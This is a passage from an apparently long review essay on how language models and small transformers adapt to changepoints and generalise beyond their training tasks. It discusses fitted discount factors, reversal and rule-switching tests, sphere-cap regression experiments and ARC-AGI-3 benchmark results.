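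None of these networks had to infer an unfamiliar hazard rate from the data alone. The hidden Markov task supplied the switching probabilities, the regression task had one change per sequence, and the coin sources kept the same rule for swaps throughout training. A stricter test would mix sequences with frequent swaps and sequences with rare ones, and check whether a network's predictions adjust faster to a possible swap after several have already occurred in the sequence.

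Old environments can also return. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey systems with fixed weights that learn from the rewards in their context, and note that evidence from an earlier situation can become useful again when that situation recurs. They argue that average reward and success on new tasks do not show whether a system recovers after a change, and that the field has no shared standard for reporting recovery. The switching coins cannot test for recurrence, because every segment gets a new coin. If the first coin came back after a hundred tosses of another, a predictor that had stored the first coin's bias would need only enough tosses to recognise it, while one that had discarded the bias would have to estimate it again.

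## How pretrained language models handle shifting evidence

The networks in the last two sections trained on data that drifted or switched. General language models train on text, where topics and speakers change all the time but a coin's bias rarely changes halfway through a list of tosses. Checking whether these models can follow such a change tests how widely premise 2 holds.

### A discount on past belief

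Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, propose that a language model predicts like a Bayesian who forgets part of what she believes before each new observation. Her belief gives a probability to every possible value of an unknown θ, such as a coin's bias. She raises each probability to the power γ, rescales the results so that they sum to 1, and then updates on the new observation as usual:

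discounted belief(θ) ∝ [previous belief(θ)]^γ.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 she forgets nothing. If every bias was equally likely at the start, γ = 0.5 makes six heads and two tails count as three heads and one tail.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on two tasks, each with 100 observations and a change at the 51st. In one, a loaded die starts to favour a different face. In the other, the mean of noisy readings with a variance of 1 jumps from 2 to −2. At each step, they gave the model all the earlier observations and converted its scores for the possible next outcomes into probabilities, so the model did not have to state them in words.

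They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one with further training in following requests). For each model and task, they searched for the discount γ that gave forecasts with the lowest total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own. The best γ was always below 1, and it was lower in the instruction-tuned versions, which means those versions forget faster. The paper shows the individual values only in a chart and states no recovery time, but a constant discount implies one. In the task with the jumping mean, each new reading multiplies the average distance between the estimate and the new mean by γ. At γ = 0.9, the distance halves in about seven readings.

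The models' forecasts stayed close to those of the fitted filter, with a divergence that was typically less than 13% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the updating is sound, and they attribute the rest of the error, which is the gap between the fitted filter and the true probabilities, to poor priors and to the discounting itself. But part of that gap is unavoidable, because no predictor can know about the new face before it turns up.

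### Discounts fitted to coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had already used a very similar design in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Their coin has a 75% chance of heads for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. Their filter keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, and multiplies both by γ before adding each new flip. After a long sequence, the filter is the same as exponential smoothing with K = 1 − γ.

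The table gives the γ fitted to each model. The last two columns are calculated from γ, assuming the model behaves exactly like its fitted filter. The typical error is the standard deviation of the forecast for a coin with a 75% chance of heads.

| Model | Fitted γ | Flips until the new coin has 90% of the weight | Typical error while nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 25 | 0.09 |
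| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 6 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 3 | 0.26 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 2 | 0.31 |

At the bottom of the table, the latest flip gets 69% of the weight, so the forecast comes close to Gigerenzer's recency heuristic. After a single tail, it gives heads a probability of at most 0.31, even if the coin has favoured heads all along. Gupta and colleagues also report that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster, but this holds for only two of the three pairs in the table, as Mistral's instruction-tuned version forgets more slowly than its base.

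Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to the models' prior beliefs and much less to how they update them. They asked each model to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 wordings, and every model favoured heads. Telling a base model that the coin had a different bias hardly helped, as it usually still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing it the results of flips worked better. Three flips reduced the error considerably, though even 100 did not eliminate it in Llama-3.1-8B.

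The priors can explain the early errors but probably not those that remain after 100 flips. A filter with Llama-3.1-8B's γ of 0.88 keeps only 8% of its starting counts after 20 flips, so its prior has almost no effect by the hundredth. If the filter describes the model, forgetting is the more likely cause of the later errors, because a predictor that never holds more than about eight flips' worth of data cannot converge on the true bias.

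The two papers differ on what produces the discount. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts were closer to the fitted filter at steps where the model attended more to past observations, with a correlation of −0.85 between attention and divergence from the filter. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention and the quality of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues measured their correlation across the steps of a sequence, so it may arise only because attention and divergence both change as the list of observations grows.

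### Forgetting is not detection

A filter with a constant discount gives old readings too little weight while the mean is stable and too much after it jumps. In the task where the mean jumps from 2 to −2, a filter with γ = 0.9 is no more accurate than an average of 19 readings, even after a thousand readings with the same mean. When the first reading of −2 arrives, the filter lowers its estimate only from 2 to 1.6. A filter with γ = 0.3 would lower its estimate to −0.8, but while the mean is stable it would be no more accurate than an average of two readings.

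A predictor that looks for changes can avoid this trade-off, as in the swapped coin example in the previous section. People also adjust how much they learn from each observation. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which people learned more from surprising observations when the task contained changepoints, and less when the surprises were one-off outliers.

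The fitted discounts do not show whether a language model behaves like a constant discounter or a changepoint predictor. Both papers compare discounting with a filter without discounting, and both use sequences with one change in the middle. On such a sequence, a γ below 1 would also fit an exact changepoint predictor better than a γ of 1, because that predictor also drops the data from before the change. Gupta and colleagues write that the discount varies over time, although they fit a single value to each model. A better test would include long sequences without any change, where a constant discounter's forecasts would keep fluctuating and a changepoint predictor's would stabilize.

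### Choosing after the odds reverse

Reversal learning, unlike forecasting the next flip, requires participants to act. They repeatedly choose between two slot machines, and at some point the better machine becomes the worse one without notice. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave this task to Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and others fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. The first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials.

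In 32 runs with different random seeds, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the second machine. In some runs it chose the first machine every time, long after the swap. In others it split its choices about evenly, as if it were guessing. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on which Centaur is based switched more clearly. A three-parameter learning rule that gives each new reward half the weight also switched more clearly, so even a constant discount on older rewards is enough for this task.

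Centaur's failure is surprising because its training data included a similar task with several reversals, and it predicted another learner's choices better than Llama did. Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting choices and making them with a rule that usually repeats the previous choice. When the rule predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones, it goes wrong mainly around the switch, but if it has to make all the choices itself, it may never switch. The person's earlier choices already reflect the change, so a model can predict well by copying them, without learning to detect the change from the rewards. This limits what we can conclude from premise 1 when the training data record the behaviour of someone who has already adapted.

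When a model chooses between options, its choices also determine which evidence it sees. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on two slot machines whose odds never changed. When one machine was clearly better, the models settled on it and rarely re-checked the other. When the machines were equally good, the models almost always chose the first one on the first trial and often stayed with it. Such a player would notice if its own machine got worse, as in Centaur's task, but not if the other one got better.

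Some changes follow a schedule. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which one machine always pays, the other never does, and they swap roles every two trials. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss wins half the time, because the first trial after every swap is a loss, while one who has worked out the schedule can win every time. Li and colleagues tested 16 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, on seven kinds of task and found that this kind of pattern was especially difficult for them.

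They also ran an ordinary reversal task with payout odds of 80% and 20%, but its scoring is questionable. The score compares how often a model chooses a machine with how often that machine pays out, so a model that always chose the better machine would lose marks.

### Rule switching in newer models

More recent tests use rules that switch all at once. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, asked people and models to respond "left" or "right" to four nonsense words. From time to time, the correct response to every word reversed without notice. A learner that treats each word separately has to make four errors to relearn them all, but one that recognises the switch can reverse its other three answers after a single error. A plain discount cannot do this, because it only weakens the old answers, which the learner needs to remember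 in order to reverse them.

In some sessions, models reached about 80% accuracy on the trial after the first error, and people reached over 90%. Zeng and Wang selected these sessions by their accuracy on that trial, so the frequency of such sessions is more informative than the accuracy within them. They were less common among models than among people, and more common among commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than among the Llama and Qwen models. Larger Llama and Qwen models had more of them than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit from size in their coin experiments, but they used an older family of models with at most 12 billion parameters.

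Models do better on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. In the version used in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the rule changes after five correct choices in a row. When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants. When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to one they had already ruled out. They therefore had more trouble keeping to what they had inferred than noticing the change. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), by contrast, most errors repeated an old rule, although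 one such error per change is hard to avoid when the participant isn't told that the rule has changed.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studies the problem in a more realistic setting, where models acted as agents, completing scheduling tasks by calling software tools. Three groups of tools did the same job, but only one group worked at any time, and the working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session. Control sessions without a change make it possible to distinguish a failure to adapt from other habits.

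DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 86% of its calls to the working group when nothing had changed, but only 53% after a return to an earlier group and 40% after a change to a new one. GPT-5.5 made 52% of its calls to the working group both when nothing had changed and after a return to an earlier group, but only 25% after a change to a new one. Its share was low mostly because it often called several groups at once, which wasted calls but let it complete 87% of the tasks even when the working group was new.

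Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. On a score that multiplies the shares from each period after a possible change, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely improved. The two stronger models could evidently follow a good switching rule but did not adopt it unprompted. The rule suits this test because a tool fails only when its group is not the working one. If tools sometimes failed by chance, the rule would cause many needless switches.

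### The effect of explicit reasoning

Reasoning before answering can change how a model weighs old evidence, although Zhang and colleagues describe the discount as intrinsic to each model. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a four-button game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to identify the 90% button after 2 to 15 presses. The researchers fitted a memory parameter that ranges from forgetful, where recent evidence counts most, to stubborn, where early evidence counts most. With extended reasoning, models usually moved from either extreme towards weighing all the evidence equally, and they repeated their previous choice less often.

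In one game, the evidence favoured button C at first and button A from about the eleventh press. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b switched to A with high reasoning effort but stayed with C with low effort. The odd button never changed during a game, so it was correct to weight all the evidence equally. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can help a model accumulate evidence better, but it does not show that reasoning teaches a model to discard evidence when the environment changes. Extended reasoning improved the final answer much more than the choice of which button to press.

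The fitted discounts are the findings least likely to apply to current models. They come from models with at most about 8 billion parameters, released by 2024, which predicted the next outcome without reasoning first. As Gupta and colleagues note, researchers cannot directly repeat the measurement on closed models whose output scores are unavailable. Centaur's weak reversal may also be specific to its fine-tuning, since its base model did better. The card-sorting results suggest that newer models can switch quickly when feedback is reliable. With an 80-to-20 slot machine, a single loss may be bad luck, so a model has to estimate how many losses indicate a change.

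## How far in-context learning reaches beyond its training tasks

Premise 3 is that the learned procedure also works in environments outside the training distribution. Researchers test this by training small transformers on tasks they generate themselves, so they know exactly what the training contained. In most of these experiments, each task is a function that the model has to infer from pairs of x and y.

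"New" can mean three different things here. Suppose training draws lines y = wx with slopes between −1 and 1.

- **A new task from the same distribution.** The test slope is 0.37. Training never happened to use that exact slope, but it could have.
- **A task outside the support but of the same form.** The test slope is 5.
- **A task of another form.** The test function is a sine wave, or a line plus a sine wave.

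Least squares makes no assumption about the size of the slope, so it handles slopes of 0.37 and 5 equally well. For a sine wave, it can only return the best-fitting line. A transformer that had learned least squares would do the same in both cases. A test can also change the inputs while keeping the function familiar, for example if x reaches 10 in the test but never exceeded 1 in training.

### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

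Garg and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), tested a transformer on linear functions with new weights drawn from the training distribution. With 20 weights and no noise, least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples. The transformer's normalised error was 0.02 at that point and 0.0006 after 40 examples, which they consider too low for a model to reach by relying on function weights memorised in training.

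In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained each transformer on a fixed list of tasks, which made memorising worthwhile. Each task was a set of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution, and each sequence gave up to 16 noisy examples. They compared the transformers with a memorising predictor, the Bayesian mixture over the listed tasks, and a general one, ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues later made a similar comparison with urns.

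With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With longer lists, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same list made a model memorise more if the list was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

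The transformer generalised even though its training tasks did not densely cover the space of possible tasks. In eight dimensions, a rough calculation puts the nearest of 32,768 training tasks about 0.9 away from a new one, when a typical weight vector has a length of 2.8. With that many training tasks, the transformer matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising predictor still did much worse. The threshold also grew only about linearly with the number of regression weights, to roughly 65,000 tasks for 32 weights. Penalising large network weights lowered the threshold, and adding capacity to a small network raised it. Both results fit the bias towards simple solutions that Wurgaft and colleagues propose.

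Raventós and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same normal distribution as their finite list of training tasks, so their result concerns the mildest of the three kinds of novelty. Strictly, though, any task missing from the list is outside the support. Another mild change is to keep the same tasks but alter their proportions. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) considers a model trained on a mixture of smooth and rough functions and then tested mostly on one type. It proves that transformers can adapt optimally to the difficulty of the task and stay accurate under certain shifts of this kind.

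### Functions outside the training families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. One mixture combined linear functions that use all 20 inputs with linear functions that use only two. After 16 examples, the model did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so having to identify the family hardly increased its error. A model trained only on the two-input functions did badly on those that use all 20, although both kinds are linear.

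The researchers also trained a model on lines and cosine waves, then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum but erratic when both mattered. We would expect this failure under the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian mixture over lines and waves can't fit the sum well either when neither family contains it.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also changed the frequency of the waves. The average training frequency was 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Models handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to learn functions.

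### Training on part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures more exactly how far outside the training support a transformer can generalize. Its tasks are linear functions y = w · x, where the weight vector w is a ten-dimensional unit vector, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training draws w from a cap, which contains every point on the sphere within an angle φ of a fixed pole. A cap of 90° is half the sphere, and a cap of 180° is the whole sphere.

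The researchers trained twelve transformers, one for each cap from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 examples per context. They then tested each model in narrow bands at increasing angles from the pole, up to the opposite side of the sphere. Models trained on caps below about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low and roughly the same at every test angle. When the labels contained noise with a variance of 0.25, this threshold rose to about 135°.

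The models did succeed on tasks outside the training support, but that region is small. Most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers 94% of the surface and a 135° cap more than 99%. The successful models were therefore generalizing to only the last few per cent of possible tasks, although those tasks were far from the training tasks in angle. But coverage alone cannot explain the threshold, because in three dimensions a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere and the threshold was still near 120°. Using three or ten layers instead of two didn't change the threshold either.

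The threshold also appeared in other kinds of task, where the test functions again had the same form as the training functions but parameters outside the training support. It was about 135° in a classification version, where the label records only whether w · x is positive. For a small nonlinear network with 12 parameters, it was about 60° when the researchers drew all the parameters from one sphere and about 135° when they drew each layer's parameters from a separate sphere.

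### The nearest allowed task

Take a model trained on a 120° cap and a target at 175°, almost opposite the pole. The nearest vector in the cap is at 120°, which is 55° away from the target. If the inputs are independent with a variance of 1, using one weight vector in place of another gives an expected squared error equal to the squared distance between them. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 55°, this is

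2 − 2 cos 55° = 0.85.

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so picking the nearest allowed task is hardly better than ignoring the data. The trained model did far better. Goddard and colleagues later sorted models into good and bad generalisers, using a cut-off that corresponded to an error of 0.04 at this test angle.

The optimal Bayesian predictor for the cap cannot match this performance. It starts with zero probability on every vector outside the cap, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. With many examples and little noise, its estimate approaches the vector in the cap nearest the target. With more noise, it averages over several vectors in the cap, and the average can lie inside the sphere, closer to the target than any one of them. But for this target, no average of vectors in the cap has an error below 0.25, so a model with a lower error has not learned the optimal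 Bayesian predictor for its training distribution.

Counting colours in the urn experiments similarly departed from the training optimum. Among the networks trained on switching coins, those that most closely matched the exact predictor seemed the least robust to unfamiliar patterns.

Beating the Bayesian predictor does not always mean that a model predicts well. Goddard and colleagues report that models trained on caps of 45° or more beat it at 175°. At that angle, however, the nearest vector in a 45° cap has an error of 3.3, more than three times the error of always predicting zero.

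Why training stops short of the optimum is an open question. One plausible reason is that knowing a vector lies in a wide cap gives little information. In ten dimensions, the 120° cap rules out only 6% of the sphere, and least squares is accurate anyway after enough examples, so ignoring the cap's boundary barely raises the training loss. The boundary of a 15° cap is much more informative, so ignoring it raises the loss more.

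### The number of tasks and the price of generality

In these experiments, training could draw any vector in the cap. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048, for every size of cap, and trained four models for each combination, or 480 in all. They found three regimes:

- **In-weights learning.** With too few tasks, models fitted their training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
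- **Generalisation within the cap.** With enough tasks from a narrow cap, models solved new tasks inside it and failed outside.
- **Generalisation over the whole sphere.** With enough tasks from a wide cap, models also solved tasks on the opposite side.

Both the number of tasks and their variety therefore matter. Training on a thousand similar tasks can teach a model to solve another like them without preparing it for very different ones. For a language model, this suggests that adding more text of the same kinds would support premise 3 less than adding new kinds. However, nobody knows how to measure the angle between two tasks in text.

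General solutions are less accurate than specialised ones when the context is short. For a 15° cap, a specialist with no examples can predict the pole, with an expected error of at most 2 − 2 cos 15°, or 0.07. Least squares, using the shortest weight vector that fits the data, has an average error of 0.5 after five noiseless examples, 0.1 after nine and zero after ten. The trained models showed the same trade-off. Specialised models beat least squares on short contexts from their own cap, while the general models performed much like least squares. In long contexts, the model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on its own tasks.

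Changepoints make this trade-off harder because they leave a predictor with little context from the new environment. The specialist recovers first if that environment resembles those in training, but otherwise it may never recover.

Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find a related trade-off in how often training should include extreme tasks. A standard normal distribution makes a parameter value of 6 about 65 million times less likely than a value of 0, while a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, makes it only 169 times less likely. They show theoretically that heavier tails help a model identify the right task after a shift, but that models trained on them generalise worse when training data are limited, so covering unlikely tasks requires more data. They tested this on random processes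 that drift back towards a mean, among other numerical tasks.

### Larger weights and missing directions

In the sphere experiments, rotating the weight vector does not change the typical size of the labels, so the numbers in the context resemble those from training and only the relation between x and y is new. Changing the vector's length does change the typical size of the labels. Models that Goddard and colleagues trained on caps of 45° or more could handle vectors shorter than 1, although all their training vectors had length 1.

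Vectors longer than those in training are harder for transformers. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range. The form of the functions stayed the same and there was no noise, so ordinary polynomial regression remained exact. The table gives the transformer's results for straight lines. The last column compares its error with that of always predicting zero.

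| Range of test coefficients | Squared error | Share of zero-prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

The same pattern held for polynomials up to degree six and for a nonlinear function of ten inputs. Naim and colleagues call it a "cliff-shaped collapse". As a share of the zero-prediction error, the decline looks steep but not sudden, and the model still captures most of the function at twice the training range. But a textbook method makes no error here, so the result counts clearly against premise 3 for this type of novelty.

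Part of the cause is the architecture. Transformers usually normalise their internal values just before the output, which limits how large a prediction can be. When the researchers trained a model without this step, the limit disappeared but the errors hardly changed. They also tried longer training, a wider training range and dividing the labels in each prompt by their own scale, and say that none of these removed the failure. It is puzzling that rescaling the labels didn't help. After rescaling, a line with coefficients ten times larger gives the same prompt as the original, so a model that can solve one should be able to solve the other.

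Transformers may be unusually weak at generalizing beyond their training tasks. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer was brittle when the targets came from an unfamiliar distribution, whereas gradient descent was not. BaseConv, a model with a different architecture, had an error 10,000 times lower on such targets when the researchers applied it repeatedly.

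Other failures occur when training leaves out a direction. If every training function gives the third input a weight of zero, training never rewards the model for using that input, and the model may fail on a test function that depends on it, however many examples it gets. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested models on weight vectors at right angles to those in training, and the models failed. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar evidence that transformers trained on least squares fail under shifts that least squares would handle, and interprets it as a sign that they memorise features of the training distribution.

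*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for new combinations of directions covered in training. If some training functions use only the first input and others use only the second, a test function that uses both has zero probability under the training distribution. The paper proves that a linear-attention model can still bring its error close to the noise level on such functions if the prompt is long enough, and ordinary transformers did so in experiments. But covering every direction is not always enough. The models trained on narrow caps failed outside them, even though the vectors in a narrow cap span all ten dimensions.

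### Changed inputs

The examples so far have changed the function but kept the inputs familiar. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) examines changes in the inputs, and finds that the transformer model it analyses is robust to a shift in their mean but sensitive to a change in their covariance, which describes how widely they vary and how they vary together. For example, suppose a layer estimates a slope by averaging the products of x and y. If x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average is the slope. If the variance rises to 4, the estimate is four times too large, unless the layer has learned to measure the variance from the context.

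Naim and colleagues studied a transformer's attention when only the last x, for which it must predict y, leaves the training range. In the first layer, attention concentrated on fewer and fewer positions. When the last x could be as large as 9, attention was as concentrated as if it had been spread evenly over 1.8 positions, so the layer hardly used the rest of the context. Flattening the attention did not repair the predictions, even in models trained with flattened attention from the start, so the concentration may be only part of the cause.

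More varied training inputs also seem to help models generalise to new inputs. Goddard and colleagues drew the inputs instead of the weights from a cap and again saw models begin to generalise, at about 105°, though the transition was much less clean. They suggest that earlier models may have failed on new inputs because their training inputs varied too little.

### New combinations of familiar steps

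A task can be new even when every step in it is familiar. This kind of novelty falls between a new parameter value and an entirely new form, and it may be the most relevant kind for language models. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks made of T steps, each chosen from D possible operations. Ten operations and five steps give 10⁵ (100,000) tasks. They prove that training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D can be enough to learn all of them.

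The main experiment used parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. Transformers generalised to a vast number of unseen tasks when the prompt combined examples with written intermediate steps. Working through the positions one by one turns an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones. Transformers reportedly generalised in a similar way in arithmetic and translation.

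A combination can also be less new than it looks. Sorting a list before finding its most common element gives the same answer as finding that element directly, so a model that has learned only to find the element can pass a test of the combination. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) controls how far test combinations differ from those in training, and attributes the large differences between models to two factors, composition equivalence and module coverage.

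*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats such combinations within the Bayesian account. A model can never infer a task from its context if that task had zero probability in pretraining. But it can still complete the task if someone supplies a plan that breaks it into tasks with positive probability. Errors accumulate from step to step, so one unfamiliar or unstable step can spoil the result.

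Similar reasoning applies to familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions, such as a company's private name for a common operation. If the same odd name appears throughout the prompt, it misleads the model by a fixed amount, while the evidence for the right task grows with each example. Suppose the name makes a wrong task 1,000 times more plausible than the right one, and each example favours the right task by a factor of three. Seven examples then outweigh the name, since 3⁷ is 2,187. If every example uses a different odd name, the misleading evidence can grow too, and more examples may not help. These guarantees are for an idealised predictor, and they hold for a real model only if it closely approximates that predictor.

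Tong and colleagues assume in their theory that the plan is given, and they do not explain how a model would find one. In an unfamiliar environment, finding the plan may be the hardest part.

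## Adapting to unfamiliar games and puzzles

The experiments in the previous section required knowing all the training data, which outsiders cannot know for a commercial model. Researchers can test premise 3 for larger systems by controlling the training themselves, as DeepMind did in a simulated world, or by writing new tasks and keeping them secret.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players, and the agent receives a reward only while the game's goal is satisfied. A task may require the agent to experiment, use tools or divide up work with other players.

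The training loop resembles the one for coins, with reward in place of log loss. The program draws a task, and the agent plays it for one or more trials. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Suppose the reward is in one of ten boxes and stays in that box for every trial. An agent that opens the boxes in random order opens 5.5 on average in the first trial. If it remembers where the reward was, it needs to open only one in each later trial. Training therefore rewards an agent for exploring early and using what it finds. At test time the weights stay fixed, so any improvement between trials has to come from memory.

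The researchers claim that AdA adapts to held-out tasks about as quickly as people do. Hoppmann and Scholz treat AdA as the high point of a line of agents that adapt through memory, and emphasise the automated curriculum that selected its training tasks. The held-out tasks were still XLand tasks, with the same kinds of objects and goals as in training. AdA's success therefore mostly concerns one of the three senses of novelty, new tasks of a familiar form.

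### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of games designed to be unfamiliar to everyone. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to infer both by acting. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

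The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can bounce off or contain one another. They use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The developers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions joined together.

Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which involves a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

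This secrecy is a response to problems with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, which is the correct code for ARC, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The foundation concludes that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. It adds that a laboratory could go further, without seeing any private puzzles, by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles and training on the solutions. If those covered the space of possible puzzles densely enough, the model would hardly need to adapt to a new one.

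### Scoring against people

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level a model completes, its score is the square of

human actions / model actions,

up to a limit slightly above human efficiency. The human figure is roughly the median among the testers who completed that level. If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. (In practice, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number.) Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

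Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that completes only the tutorial level, at human efficiency, scores 6.7% on that game.

The foundation says that humans can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation required only that at least two of them finish it, so a typical person may not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

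### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. All come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the grid to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release, March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
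| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

At release, the best score equaled completing only four tutorial levels in total at human efficiency across all 55 games, assuming each game has five levels. Differences between models with scores this low mean little. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the first published results, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third at 0.25%. The foundation later revised the scoring rules, and its April paper ranks Opus 4.6 first.

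ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the next two scores in the table. ARC Prize then changed the conditions slightly by rewriting its instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward from turn to turn, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The new instructions may account for some of the early improvement, but they can't explain the rise from 7.8% to the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), or the further rise to 62.7%.

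### What the model can remember

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old parts of a long conversation, which OpenAI calls compaction.

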